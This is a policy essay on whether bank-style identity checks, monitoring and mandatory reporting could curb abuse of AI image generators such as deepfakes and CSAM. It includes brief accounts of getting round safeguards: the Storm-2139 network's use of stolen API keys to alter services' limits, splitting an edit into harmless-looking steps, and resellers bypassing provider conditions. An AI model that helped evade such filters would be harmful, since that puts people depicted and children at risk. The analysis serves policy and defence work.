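No regulator has yet ruled on whether X did enough. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on January 12, according to a timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. On February 3 it decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, which left the standalone Grok service largely out of reach. It then announced an audit of X and Grok using its own accounts. On October 14 it narrowed the investigation, which was still open, to X's duties on illegal content and on users' complaints and reports. Before Ofcom can find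 that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional decision and let the company respond.

### South Korea's real-name rule

South Korea offers a longer test of whether identity checks deter people, though it involved comments rather than images. From 2007, it required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. Users could still post under a nickname, which hid their identity from other readers but not from the website. A KYC rule for image generators would do something close to this.

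South Korea required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The country's communications regulator found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of the total to 13.0 percent over about a year. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in August 2012, partly because it saw no meaningful drop in illegal posts.

Making a fake nude takes a little more planning than posting a nasty comment, and in many places the penalty is heavier, so a user who knows the company has his name might hesitate longer. But if real-name rules strongly affected impulsive behavior in general, Korea's rule would probably have changed the Korean figure by more than a percentage point.

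### When the name belongs to somebody else

Deterrence and tracing both depend on the account being in the user's own name. Banks have had decades to work on this and still get it wrong fairly often. In a 2024 analysis, FinCEN linked about 1.6 million of the reports it received in 2021, or 42 percent, to misuse of identity, such as impersonating a customer or evading a check. Those reports covered $212 billion in suspicious activity. They describe suspected rather than proven fraud, and many of the reports involved criminals who took over real customers' accounts.

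Some false identities rely on forged documents, which image generators have made easier to produce. An image company that adopted identity checks would therefore have to guard partly against the use of products like its own. FinCEN warned banks in November 2024 that criminals were using AI-generated images of documents and faces to get past identity checks. Earlier that year, a reporter for the news site 404 Media passed a cryptocurrency exchange's check with a fake ID from an online service. OpenAI requires a physical ID card, and sometimes a selfie, presumably to make this harder.

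Borrowed identities are harder to detect, because the document is genuine and the face matches it. Banks call people who lend their accounts to criminals money mules. In a 2023 operation coordinated by Europol, the European Union's police agency, investigators in 26 countries identified more than 10,000 of them. Someone willing to lend a bank account for a fee would probably lend an image-generator account for less, since doing so seems less serious.

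OpenAI's limit of one account per person helps somewhat, even when the check fails to identify the real user. It raises the price of verified accounts, because a seller needs a new person for each one and each person who lends an identity risks being questioned by the police. To use invented numbers, if a throwaway account is free and a borrowed one costs $50, a user who expects to lose the account after 10 pictures pays $5 a picture. That would matter much more to a schoolboy than to a fraud gang that hopes to make thousands of dollars from each clip.

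The schoolboy could also use an older brother's driver's license, which would give investigators the wrong name but still lead them to his household. If a professional buys an identity from a stranger in another country, the name may not help investigators find the buyer.

### Stolen keys and the Storm-2139 case

An API key is a string of characters that works much like a password. A developer's software sends it with each request, and the provider bills the customer it belongs to. Someone who steals a key can therefore use an account whose owner may have passed every identity check.

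Microsoft, which had proposed KYC for AI in 2023, sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In February 2025 it amended the complaint to name four of them, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, as members of a network it calls Storm-2139. It alleged that the network used customers' stolen credentials to get into AI services, including Microsoft's, altered what the services could do, and resold the access. Buyers used the access to make sexual images, including some of celebrities.

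The customers whose keys the network used were legitimate businesses. Even if Microsoft had held perfect identity records on them, investigators who looked up the account behind a fake nude of an actress would have found a company that had no part in making it. Microsoft got closer to the people responsible through its own investigation and the lawsuit. The court let it seize a website central to the operation, and suspected members then began blaming one another, some of them in emails to Microsoft's lawyers.

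Developers often leak keys and other credentials. The security company GitGuardian counted almost 24 million newly exposed passwords, keys and similar secrets in public code on GitHub in 2024, though most have nothing to do with AI and many no longer work.

Knowing the customer can still help when a key is stolen, though not in the way proponents usually have in mind. The records would not identify the thief, but they might help the provider cut off access sooner. If a provider knows that a key belongs to a furniture retailer, it has reason to be suspicious when someone uses the key to generate pictures of actresses at three in the morning. Banks also use a customer's line of business to spot suspicious activity.

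### Other people's customers

A user can also reach a hosted model without stealing anything, through a company that already has access. On November 4, 2026, the web-hosting company Netlify announced that its customers could use OpenAI's newest image models through its gateway, a service that passes requests on to the companies running the models. According to Netlify's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst and Flare now available in AI Gateway*, developers don't need to manage their own API keys. The announcement mentions no identity check, though Netlify may be able to identify its customers well enough from their accounts and payments.

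If such a developer builds a photo app, OpenAI may know who Netlify is but not who uploaded a photograph to the app.

Resellers sometimes advertise that a model company's conditions do not bind their own customers. In *Do I need to be a Level 3 API user in OpenAI*, AI/ML API told customers in February 2025 that they could use any model whatever their level with OpenAI, apart from some that required a paid subscription. The statement concerned a text model and predated the identity checks, so it doesn't prove that anyone avoided them. In the April 2025 thread, however, a developer complained that everything sent through OpenRouter, another gateway, failed too. One complaint is weak evidence that the conditions apply to gateways' customers, but a model company can at least in principle refuse to serve those customers until they meet its conditions.

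Banks have the same problem with correspondent accounts, where they mostly judge the foreign bank rather than identify each of its customers. Many use a standard questionnaire from the Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, which covers the foreign bank's ownership, its controls and whether other banks use its account. When a payment looks suspicious, a New York bank asks the foreign bank who the customer is and what the money was for, and the foreign bank can lose its account if it answers poorly.

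An API provider could do most of this, and would have less need to ask questions because it produces every picture itself. It could require each gateway to attach a stable code for every end user, which some APIs already support as an optional field. If one code was linked to many abusive requests, the provider could block it and ask the gateway who was behind it, cutting off any gateway that never answered.

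The provider would have more trouble checking whether the gateway was telling the truth. A foreign bank usually has a regulator at home, but no comparable regulator examines gateways for image models, so the provider would have to audit the gateway itself or accept its word. A law could partly solve this problem by requiring gateways to check their customers' identities.

Strict rules could also push out small intermediaries. In a 2020 study for the Bank for International Settlements, Rice, von Peter and Boar found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, even as the value of payments grew. A model company might likewise decide that a gateway with 200 customers isn't worth auditing. Honest developers could then move to a larger gateway, but others could move to one that runs open weights on its own machines and has no model company to answer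 to.

End-user codes would not help with a nudification service, because its operator has no reason to supply accurate ones. The provider would have to recognize the service from the photographs it submits and the images it receives.

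## Whether monitoring can find abuse among billions of images

A provider that can't be sure who is using an account can still monitor the user's prompts and the images the model generates. Monitoring also works on borrowed accounts, so for image services it could matter more than the identity check.

A bank can't see what a payment is for, so it has to infer crime from the amounts, the parties and the timing. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, describes automated checks for known signs of laundering and for changes in how a customer behaves.

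An image provider has the picture itself, and a single picture can be enough to identify CSAM, but the number of pictures makes monitoring difficult. *Introducing Images 2.6* (November 4, 2026) reports that people make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, up from a little over 3 billion in September, when OpenAI published *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*. One person looking at a picture every second, day and night, would need about 127 years to view a week's output.

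### Filters before and after the picture

Software therefore does nearly all of the monitoring. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, a language model checks each request against OpenAI's policies and can refuse it before the image model runs. Another model then checks the text together with any uploaded photograph, because an innocent-sounding instruction can be abusive when applied to a picture of a particular person. The same model checks the finished image before the user sees it.

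OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how these filters performed against prompts that the company had written to produce forbidden pictures. An unsafe image got through in 1.09 percent of tests on one version of the model, Sunburst, and 1.41 percent on the other, Flare. These rates include the more than three quarters of tests in which the model made a harmless picture. Among the cases where the filters blocked something or should have, they missed about 1 in 21 on Sunburst and 1 in 15 on Flare.

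On Sunburst, 0.52 percent of sexual prompts got through, compared with 2.07 percent on the previous model. The percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one picture instead of four. With one miss in 193, the true rate could still be nearly 3 percent. OpenAI acknowledges that none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, and that the test prompts do not represent ordinary traffic.

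The card gives no figure for harmless pictures that the filters blocked by mistake, but an older one, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), does so for the image model released that March. With filters alone, the system produced unsafe pictures in 3.1 percent of tests and wrongly refused harmless requests in 10.1 percent. When the chat model could refuse requests as well, unsafe pictures fell to 2.5 percent and wrongful refusals rose to 17.0 percent. The harmless prompts were presumably similar to prohibited ones, since a service that refused a tenth of ordinary requests would soon lose its customers.

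Filters that read only text also make plenty of mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares six models on two public collections of labeled messages. It scores them by F1, which combines precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly abusive, with recall, the share of abusive cases that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

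The scores ranged from 75.9 to 82.9 percent. A model with 80 percent precision and recall would miss one abusive message in five, and one in five of its flags would be wrong. These tests did not use requests for pictures, so they are only a rough guide to how well prompt filters work. According to the report, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

### Known pictures and new ones

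CSAM that an analyst has already identified is the easiest kind to find. Software reduces the picture to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and adds the hash to a shared list. Services then check the hash of each upload against the list. Resizing or compressing a picture changes its hash only slightly. Meta's PDQ system, for instance, produces a 256-bit hash and treats two pictures as a match if only a few bits differ, whereas unrelated pictures differ in about half. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* points developers to PDQ and to lists from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), one of which covers AI-generated material.

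Hash matching can stop a user from uploading a known abuse picture to alter it. But a newly generated image isn't on any list of known images, so services also need classifiers, which estimate whether a new picture is CSAM. *One Law, Two Problems* (Wilde, 2026) criticizes a proposed European Union law for treating the two methods as versions of the same thing.

Many companies use both hash lists and classifiers. Runway, which makes a video generator, runs both on everything its users upload and looks separately for attempts to create CSAM. It permanently bans users for any violation, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. OpenAI has used a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, according to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation*.

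Until recently, outsiders knew very little about how well such classifiers work. Fewer than five were on sale, and most companies that disclosed which one they used named Thorn's or Google's, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released its own classifier, free to vetted organizations, and published its test results.

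The results are mixed. On images that users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would find about as much abuse as its existing tool with 48 percent fewer flags. Each flag would therefore be about twice as likely to be right, though that could mean a rise from 1 percent to 2 or from 40 to 80. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports results from companies that tried the classifier early. At fal, which hosts image and video models for developers, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new CSAM. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

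The classifier also caught only 61.3 percent of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups. In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and expect other classifiers to have similar ones. If they are right, a law that required monitoring would protect children unequally until developers closed these gaps.

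### A worked example with four billion images

Even a much better classifier would struggle with rare abuse. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 of OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images is abusive. Every number in this example except the 4 billion is an assumption.

There would be 40,000 abusive images a week. A classifier that catches 99 percent of them flags 39,600 and misses 400. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of all the other images, that adds about 4 million false flags. Its precision is 39,600 divided by roughly 4.04 million, or about 1 percent. In general, if *b* is the share of images that are abusive, *c* the share of those that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of harmless images that it wrongly flags, then

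precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A second, independent check that keeps 99 percent of the true flags and 1 percent of the false ones would leave about 39,200 true flags and 40,000 false ones, raising precision to about 50 percent. If a reviewer needs a minute for each flag, the company would need nearly 1,700 full-time reviewers with one check and 33 with two.

The result depends heavily on how common abuse is, which nobody outside the company knows:

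| Share of images that are abusive | Abusive images a week | Precision after one check | Precision after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,000,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4,000 | 0.1% | 9% |

This is probably part of why fal and invideo AI got such different results from the same classifier. Their users differ, and the two companies may have defined flags and confirmed cases differently.

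A provider can also raise precision by checking only the images where abuse is more common. Suppose 1 percent of the images start from a photograph of a real person, and these include 90 percent of the abusive images. If the provider runs the first classifier only on those 40 million images, it gets about 35,600 true flags and 40,000 false ones. That is nearly as good as running both checks on everything, but it misses the 4,000 abusive images made in other ways. Banks make a similar trade-off when they concentrate on risky customers.

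The second check helps this much only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both confuse young-looking adults with children, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors. If it kept half of the false flags instead of 1 percent, precision would be about 2 percent. Classifiers trained on real abuse material tend to miss different things than classifiers that combine a nudity detector with an age estimate, so pairing the two kinds might help. A second classifier bought from the same small group of suppliers might make the same mistakes as the first. A human reviewer is the usual second check for CSAM, and organizations that want OpenAI's classifier for free must have a way to review what it flags, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026).

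Banks' monitoring has had low precision for years. Swift estimates that 70 to 95 percent of their alerts are false and that 2 to 10 percent lead to a report, though it warns that such data are hard to collect. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper from Columbia University, puts the average false-alert rate at 90 to 95 percent. So in the central example, one check does worse than a bank, and two do better. The comparison is loose because banks usually count an alert as false when an investigator discards it, and some of those customers may have been laundering money. Large banks are also unhappy with this record. The Wolfsberg Group gave a recent paper, *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*, the subtitle "Moving Beyond Automated Transaction Monitoring".

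How much precision a service needs depends on what it does with a flag. If it only refuses to show the image, the single check in the example blocks one harmless image in a thousand, which most people would tolerate. If it reported every flag, it would send the authorities about 100 wrong reports for each right one. Blocking images therefore requires much less precise monitoring than the reporting that a bank-style regime depends on.

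Between those extremes, a company can respond in stages. When someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now shows a warning, deletes the conversation and pauses the account for 24 hours. If the person persists, OpenAI may close the account or report them. Detection also helps only if the company forbids what the software finds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates that Grok made roughly 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. The failure there was mainly in the company's rules rather than its detection.

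### Several flags on one account

A provider can make a weak classifier more useful by counting flags for each account. Suppose an honest user makes 100 pictures in a month and the false-flag rate is again 0.1 percent. If the errors fall at random, the chance of three or more false flags is about 1 in 6,650. Someone who asks for ten abusive pictures, each with a 99 percent chance of being flagged, is almost certain to get at least three flags.

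Errors affect some customers more than others, though. A midwife who illustrates leaflets about breastfeeding may set off the filter every working day. Knowing her occupation helps a reviewer dismiss the flags quickly, just as knowing the dealer's trade helps his bank. The provider would need her occupation more than her passport number, but it would also need some reason to believe her.

OpenAI already reviews accounts for patterns of misuse related to biological weapons. Models and human reviewers examine past conversations, using signals from the image filters and other sources, and the company suspends some accounts where the misuse continues. A company could apply the same method to sexual deepfakes.

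A flag can also correctly identify abuse material but implicate an innocent person. Wilde reports that in 2024 prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia declined to open about 2,300 investigations because somebody had hijacked innocent people's social media accounts and posted abuse material. Better image classifiers would not have prevented the referrals to prosecutors, since the software had correctly recognized the material.

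### Requests split into harmless steps

Banks watch for structuring partly with extra rules that flag transactions just below the reporting threshold. *Transaction Monitoring*, by the monitoring-software vendor Unit21, gives the example of an alert for transactions above $9,700. Such rules also flag ordinary payments of $9,800.

Someone using an image model can likewise ask for a change in stages, each of which looks harmless. If a filter scored every edit for risk and blocked anything above 10, four edits that scored 4 each would all pass, although together they come to 16. As with three cash deposits of $9,500, the provider has to add them up, by comparing the latest picture with the original photograph and reading the requests as a series.

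Providers have one advantage over banks in that they can inspect the finished picture, and an abusive picture looks the same however many steps it took to make. This helps less when each part is innocent and the user combines the parts elsewhere, as might happen with the clips in a fraudulent video.

To assess a user's requests together, the provider must keep earlier prompts and pictures, the records that privacy advocates worry about. It must also know when two accounts belong to the same person, which is probably the clearest case where an identity check would improve monitoring itself. The number of steps is a poor warning sign because honest users also edit in stages. OpenAI advertises Images 2.6 partly on the control it gives over successive edits.

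### What the picture doesn't show

Whether a sexual image of an adult is abusive often depends on whether the person depicted consented, which a classifier cannot detect. If two users upload the same photograph with the same prompt, the classifier must treat them alike, even if one is the woman in the photograph and the other is her former boyfriend.

Suppose 100 users each upload a picture of a woman and ask to see her in a bikini, and 60 of them have her consent. The best possible classifier could estimate that 40 percent of such requests are abusive, but it couldn't identify which ones. The company can refuse everybody and turn away 60 people who did nothing wrong, or it can serve everybody and make 40 abusive pictures. More training would not help, because neither the photograph nor the prompt shows whether the woman consented.

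Context sometimes reveals abuse. A user who uploads photographs of 30 different women and requests the same edit each time is unlikely to have consent from all of them. But a man who uploads a single photograph with a neutral prompt gives the provider no reason to suspect him, and he may be the more typical offender in a school or an office.

The provider can't see what the user will do with the picture either, because the user publishes it, as satire or as fraud, after the provider's last check. OpenAI puts an invisible watermark and a record of origin in its images, which can help a website recognize them later as AI-made but don't show whether the people pictured consented.

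Monitoring works best against CSAM, because consent and purpose don't matter there. The uncertainty is more often about age. A person the model invented has no date of birth, so a classifier can only estimate how old the figure looks. Monitoring is much weaker against sexual deepfakes of adults, and probably weakest against fraud, where the picture may contain nothing unusual.

### Checking the person in the picture

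If the concern is consent, a company could verify the person depicted instead of the customer. Companies that make talking avatars of real people, such as Synthesia and HeyGen, have asked that person to record a statement of consent on camera. A service can choose the words at the last moment to make it harder to reuse an old recording. It can then compare the face and voice with those in the material the customer wants to use.

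OpenAI moved toward requiring consent in October 2025, after users of its video generator Sora 2 made clips of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission. In a joint statement with Cranston's union and others, it promised stronger limits on copying the voices and likenesses of people who had not opted in. It blocked videos of Martin Luther King but argued that there were strong free-speech reasons to allow videos of other historical figures if their estates agreed, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*.

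An opt-in rule has a technical advantage over a list of people who have asked for protection. Suppose face-matching software mistakes one person for another once in a million comparisons. Under an opt-in rule, the software compares the uploaded face only with the person who has agreed, so it wrongly accepts a stranger one time in a million. With a list of a million protected people, it must compare each face with all of them, and it would wrongly match about 63 percent of people who aren't on the list. An opt-in rule also doesn't require people who want to be left alone to hand over their faces.

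A recorded-consent rule would mostly burden honest users. A wedding photographer can't get a recorded statement from every guest before brightening a group picture, so a service would probably have to limit the rule to edits that undress people or make them speak. Satire is harder to accommodate, because a finance minister is unlikely to agree to a sketch about himself. An exception for public figures would allow satire, but it would also allow many scams, which use famous faces because people recognize them.

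YouTube checks likenesses after publication. In October 2025 it began extending a detection tool to all creators in its Partner Program, which lets them earn money from their videos. A creator submits a government ID and a short video selfie, and YouTube looks for AI-made videos that seem to show that person. The creator can then ask for a video to be removed, and YouTube reviews the request under its privacy rules. As of that October, the tool covered faces but not voices.

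The creator is the second check in this system, and she knows whether she agreed to the video, information that no classifier or hired reviewer has. The check is the same whether the video came from ChatGPT or from a downloaded model. But the potential victim has to prove her identity and review the matches, while the person who made the video may not have identified himself to anyone.

Few victims of sexual deepfakes earn money on YouTube, and a picture that classmates pass from phone to phone never reaches the site. A consent rule for image generators would protect people without requiring them to enroll, but only at services that adopted it. Those services would refuse to make a sexual image from a person's photograph without that person's consent.

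## Whether reports to the authorities lead to action

A service can refuse to make a picture on its own, but a report is useful only if an investigator uses it. American banks have sent suspicious activity reports (SARs) to the Treasury since 1996, and American online services have reported CSAM for nearly as long. Their experience gives some idea of what to expect if image generators had to report suspicious customers.

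### What investigators do with 4.8 million reports

Financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, or about 13,000 a day, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Three years earlier the total was 4.3 million. Britain's financial intelligence unit received about 870,000 in the year to March 2024, a similar number per person.

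Nobody knows how many of these reports investigators use. About 20,000 SARs, or 0.4 percent of the year's total, named people under investigation in five FBI programs, which cover complex financial crime, terrorism, drugs, corruption and transnational gangs. That count leaves out every other agency and much of the FBI. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that police followed up a median of 4 percent of SARs at the member banks that kept track. This is probably an undercount, because investigators can read a SAR in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. Europol estimated in 2017 that about 10 percent of reports in the European Union led to further investigation, a share that had barely changed since 2006, but it had to combine figures from national units that count reports differently.

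The reports look more useful when measured by the share of investigations linked to them. In fiscal 2025, about 39 percent of the FBI's active investigations into complex financial crime were linked to SARs or to reports of large cash transactions. Across all active FBI investigations, about 15 percent were in fiscal 2023, according to RegReport's *In ’23 annual review, FinCEN shows how money-laundering reports linked to 15%* (2024). Because there are far more reports than cases, many cases can have a linked report even if investigators use only a tiny share of the reports. A link also doesn't prove that the report helped, since the report may only record that a suspect once deposited a lot of cash.

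The criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service report that 88.6 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal 2025 had at least one bank filing about the main subject, but only 11.7 percent started from a filing. So they mostly looked up the reports after they already had a suspect. Defenders of the system can fairly say that the share of reports followed up at the time understates their value, since a suspicious activity report that nobody reads in 2023 may matter in 2026. FinCEN surveyed users of its database, and 86 percent said they had used it to open a new investigation or examination. Only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

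### How much money the bank rules recover

The best-known estimate of how much laundered money is intercepted comes from a 2011 study by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. It combined earlier estimates of criminal income and concluded that criminals had laundered about $1.6 trillion in 2009, or 2.7 percent of the world economy. Governments had reported freezing or seizing roughly $3 billion. The study put the share intercepted well below 1 percent, and probably around 0.2 percent.

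Both numbers are weak, because nobody observes criminal income directly and many countries report their seizures badly or not at all. Even if the study had overstated the amount laundered fivefold, though, the share intercepted would be only about 1 percent.

In a harsher critique published in 2020, the researcher Ronald Pol asked whether anti-money-laundering policy was the world's least effective policy experiment. He compared about $3 billion a year in recovered funds with roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, and concluded that the policy affected less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. He also put compliance costs at around $300 billion a year, more than a hundred times the amount recovered.

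The cost figure is probably the least reliable part of Pol's comparison, because it scales up industry surveys, many of them paid for by companies that sell compliance software. One such company, LexisNexis Risk Solutions, put the annual cost in the United States and Canada alone at $61 billion in a study published in 2024. Banks would also do some of this work without the law, to protect themselves from fraud. The Government Accountability Office found much lower costs at the 11 American banks it examined. In 2018, compliance took about 2 percent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 percent at each of the three largest. If image services followed a similar pattern, small developers would spend a larger share of their operating expenses on compliance than large ones.

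Seizure figures also don't measure deterrence. No statistic records the dealers who never try to launder money because the bank would ask questions, or the extra cost to those who go ahead. Laundering fees give a rough idea of that cost. If a professional charges 10 percent, the rules work somewhat like a 10 percent tax on crime. Accounts of Chinese laundering networks describe fees as low as 1 or 2 percent, which suggests that the deterrent is weak for customers who can find such a network, though it may be stronger for amateurs.

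For image services, deterring abuse and helping with open cases matter more than seizing money, since a fake nude leaves no money to recover. Pol's ratio is therefore a poor guide to whether image reports would be worthwhile. The low rate of follow-up is more relevant, because someone would have to read image reports too.

### Why firms report too much

Banks can be fined for failing to report a launderer but face almost no consequences for reporting an honest customer, because the law protects them from being sued over the report. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal 2025, nearly all of it on TD Bank and none of it for filing too many reports.

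Suppose a report costs a bank *c* to file, and missing a real crime would cost it a fine of *F*. If the bank thinks the chance that a transaction is criminal, and that a regulator would catch the omission, is *p*, it saves money by reporting whenever

*p* > *c* / *F*

If a report costs a bank $100 and the fine for failing to file one is $1 million (both invented numbers), the bank should report any transaction with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to that fine. Reporting on such weak suspicion to avoid a fine is called defensive filing. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that higher fines can leave investigators worse informed, because banks file so many trivial reports that the serious ones are hard to find. He suggested lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

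American regulators accept that the problem exists. Their October 2025 guidance on when banks need not file was partly an attempt to reduce it.

Automated reporting makes the problem worse because *c* can fall to almost nothing. An image service that sent every flag straight to the authorities would spend less on reviewers, but the police would have to review the flags instead.

### A million reports about pictures nobody had generated

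In 2025, Amazon sent its reports to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs to receive the reports of child sexual abuse material that American law requires. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* lets each service decide what information to include. A large service that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $1 million if it has done so before.

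The legal duty to report affects how much companies report. In 2024 Congress extended it to child sex trafficking and the online enticement of children. Platforms sent 8,480 reports about trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). A similar duty for image generators would presumably produce many reports, though perhaps not useful ones.

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports that year, of which 1.5 million had some connection with generative AI. That was up from 67,000 in 2024, and it sounds like an explosion of AI-generated abuse. In fact most of the reports concerned material that Amazon had flagged while checking data for training its own models. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* separates them from the rest:

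| What the 2025 reports described | Reports |
|---|---|
| Possible CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | Over 12,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-generated CSAM | Over 7,000 |
| Users trying to make it by uploading a file and writing a prompt | Over 30,000 |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file through AI, with no prompt included | Over 145,000 |
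| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | Over 3,000 |
| Some connection with AI, but too little information to say what | Over 133,000 |

About 182,000 reports concerned what users had made, possessed or tried to make. Those reports cover quite different behavior, and most involved an existing abuse file. A later version of NCMEC's *Generative AI* page leaves out Amazon and gives a total of more than 400,000 reports. The categories it lists add up to only about 330,000, leaving some 70,000 reports unexplained.

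Amazon (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that its staff had since reviewed the 1,098,047 items it had reported and confirmed 4,376 as CSAM. The other 99.6 percent were false positives, and Amazon retracted those reports.

Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, traces the misunderstanding to a single box on the reporting form marked "Generative AI", which a company might tick for a newly generated image, a user's prompt or an old photograph in a training set. When NCMEC released figures for the first half of 2025, newspapers and senators took 485,000 reports with the box ticked as evidence of a flood of AI-made imagery. Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports. It later told Bloomberg that none involved AI-generated material and that it had deliberately set an over-inclusive threshold to avoid missing anything. That may have been honest caution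 rather than fear of a fine, but the effect on NCMEC was much the same as that of defensive filing.

### Reports without a suspect

Amazon's reports identified no suspects because the material came from the public web. xAI had users to report, but more than 90 percent of the 135,000 reports it sent in 2025 initially contained too little information about the user for investigators to act on, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026).

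After NCMEC complained, xAI resubmitted reports on 28,255 users with more information. Fernández (2026), writing for xAI, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that every report in 2026 included names, email addresses and phone numbers where available, and network addresses. By August, xAI was also supplying dates of birth and, where relevant, the prompts used to generate images, according to the committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

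This is some of the best evidence for KYC, since NCMEC found that information about users made reports more useful. But xAI improved its reports without checking identity documents, mostly by sending investigators details it already held or could easily collect. A legal minimum for what a report must contain might therefore do more good than an identity check, and would burden only the users a company reported.

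Invoke AI, which makes image-generation software, sent 2,838 reports in 2025, and none contained a usable location. Police closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because the reports contained too little information to investigate, according to The Washington Times (2026). Companies also rarely tell NCMEC that an image is AI-generated. Between 2023 and 2025 they labeled about 11,000 files as AI-generated, while NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000. Missing labels slow down investigators who are trying to find out which pictures may show a child who needs rescuing.

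Some companies may not be reporting at all. Of the more than 2,000 registered to report, just over 300 did so in 2025. A June letter from the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) asked NCMEC which of the companies it had contacted still had not registered or reported, and which of those had AI platforms that appeared in other reports.

### How many reports the police can handle

About 1.9 million of the 2025 reports pointed to a particular American state. NCMEC makes most domestic reports available to 61 task forces. Pizzuro (2025) told a Senate committee that this network represents more than 5,400 police and prosecutors' offices. If the task forces shared the 1.9 million reports equally, each would receive about 85 a day. Meta, which sends more reports than any other company, told the committee that police in many countries can receive more reports than they can handle.

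Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people who work with these reports, including police officers, prosecutors and company staff, for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024). They cite two estimates of the share of reports to the task forces that lead to an arrest. Pizzuro put it at 5 percent in congressional testimony, and a single police officer put it at 7.6 percent, so neither figure is a proper national count.

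The range may also be too high. The task forces received 908,762 reports in 2023, and 5 percent of that would be about 45,000. But they were making only about 10,000 arrests a year, and some of those began with undercover work rather than reports. Several reports often concern one person, which could explain some of the gap.

Grossman and colleagues argue that officers struggle both with the number of reports and with telling which are most serious. Two reports may each describe a man who uploaded one abuse picture. Investigating them would show that one man is also abusing a child at home, and would find nothing more on the other. An officer with time for only one report has to guess which to investigate. Opening the attached file may also require a warrant if nobody at the company has looked at it, because of court decisions that treat NCMEC as part of the government.

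A verified name would help somewhat. It would save investigators a subpoena to an internet provider, and they could check sooner whether the reported user works with children or has a criminal record, though they still wouldn't know what he does at home.

Reports can do a lot of good even when only a few percent lead to arrests. One officer told Grossman and colleagues that 3.8 percent of his state's reports in 2022 led to the rescue of a child or to help for a child facing sexual blackmail. NCMEC says investigators have identified more than 275 victims of AI-generated CSAM, and that in many cases the offender knew the child and had direct access to them.

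Reports from ordinary platforms can lead police even to people who use downloaded models. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt's *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* describes a Wisconsin man who allegedly made thousands of abuse images with Stable Diffusion. No image service could have reported him for that. But he allegedly sent some of the images to a 15-year-old boy on Instagram in October 2023, and NCMEC flagged the messages. Police arrested him in May 2024 and found the images on his devices.

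### How the two reporting systems differ

An image-reporting law could borrow from either system, and the differences would matter quite a lot:

| | Bank reports | CSAM reports |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect a crime, and must monitor for signs of one | The service actually knows of an apparent crime, and need not look |
| Contents | A set form that identifies the suspect where possible | Whatever the service chooses to include |
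| Recipient | FinCEN, a government bureau | NCMEC, a nonprofit that passes reports to the police |
| Secrecy | The bank may not reveal the report to the customer | The service may share the report's contents only with NCMEC, the police or under legal process, but has no separate rule on tipping off |
| Legal protection | Broad immunity for reporting | Immunity with exceptions, such as for malice or intentional misconduct |
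| Feedback | Mostly general advice and statistics | NCMEC comments on quality, and police may report outcomes but need not |

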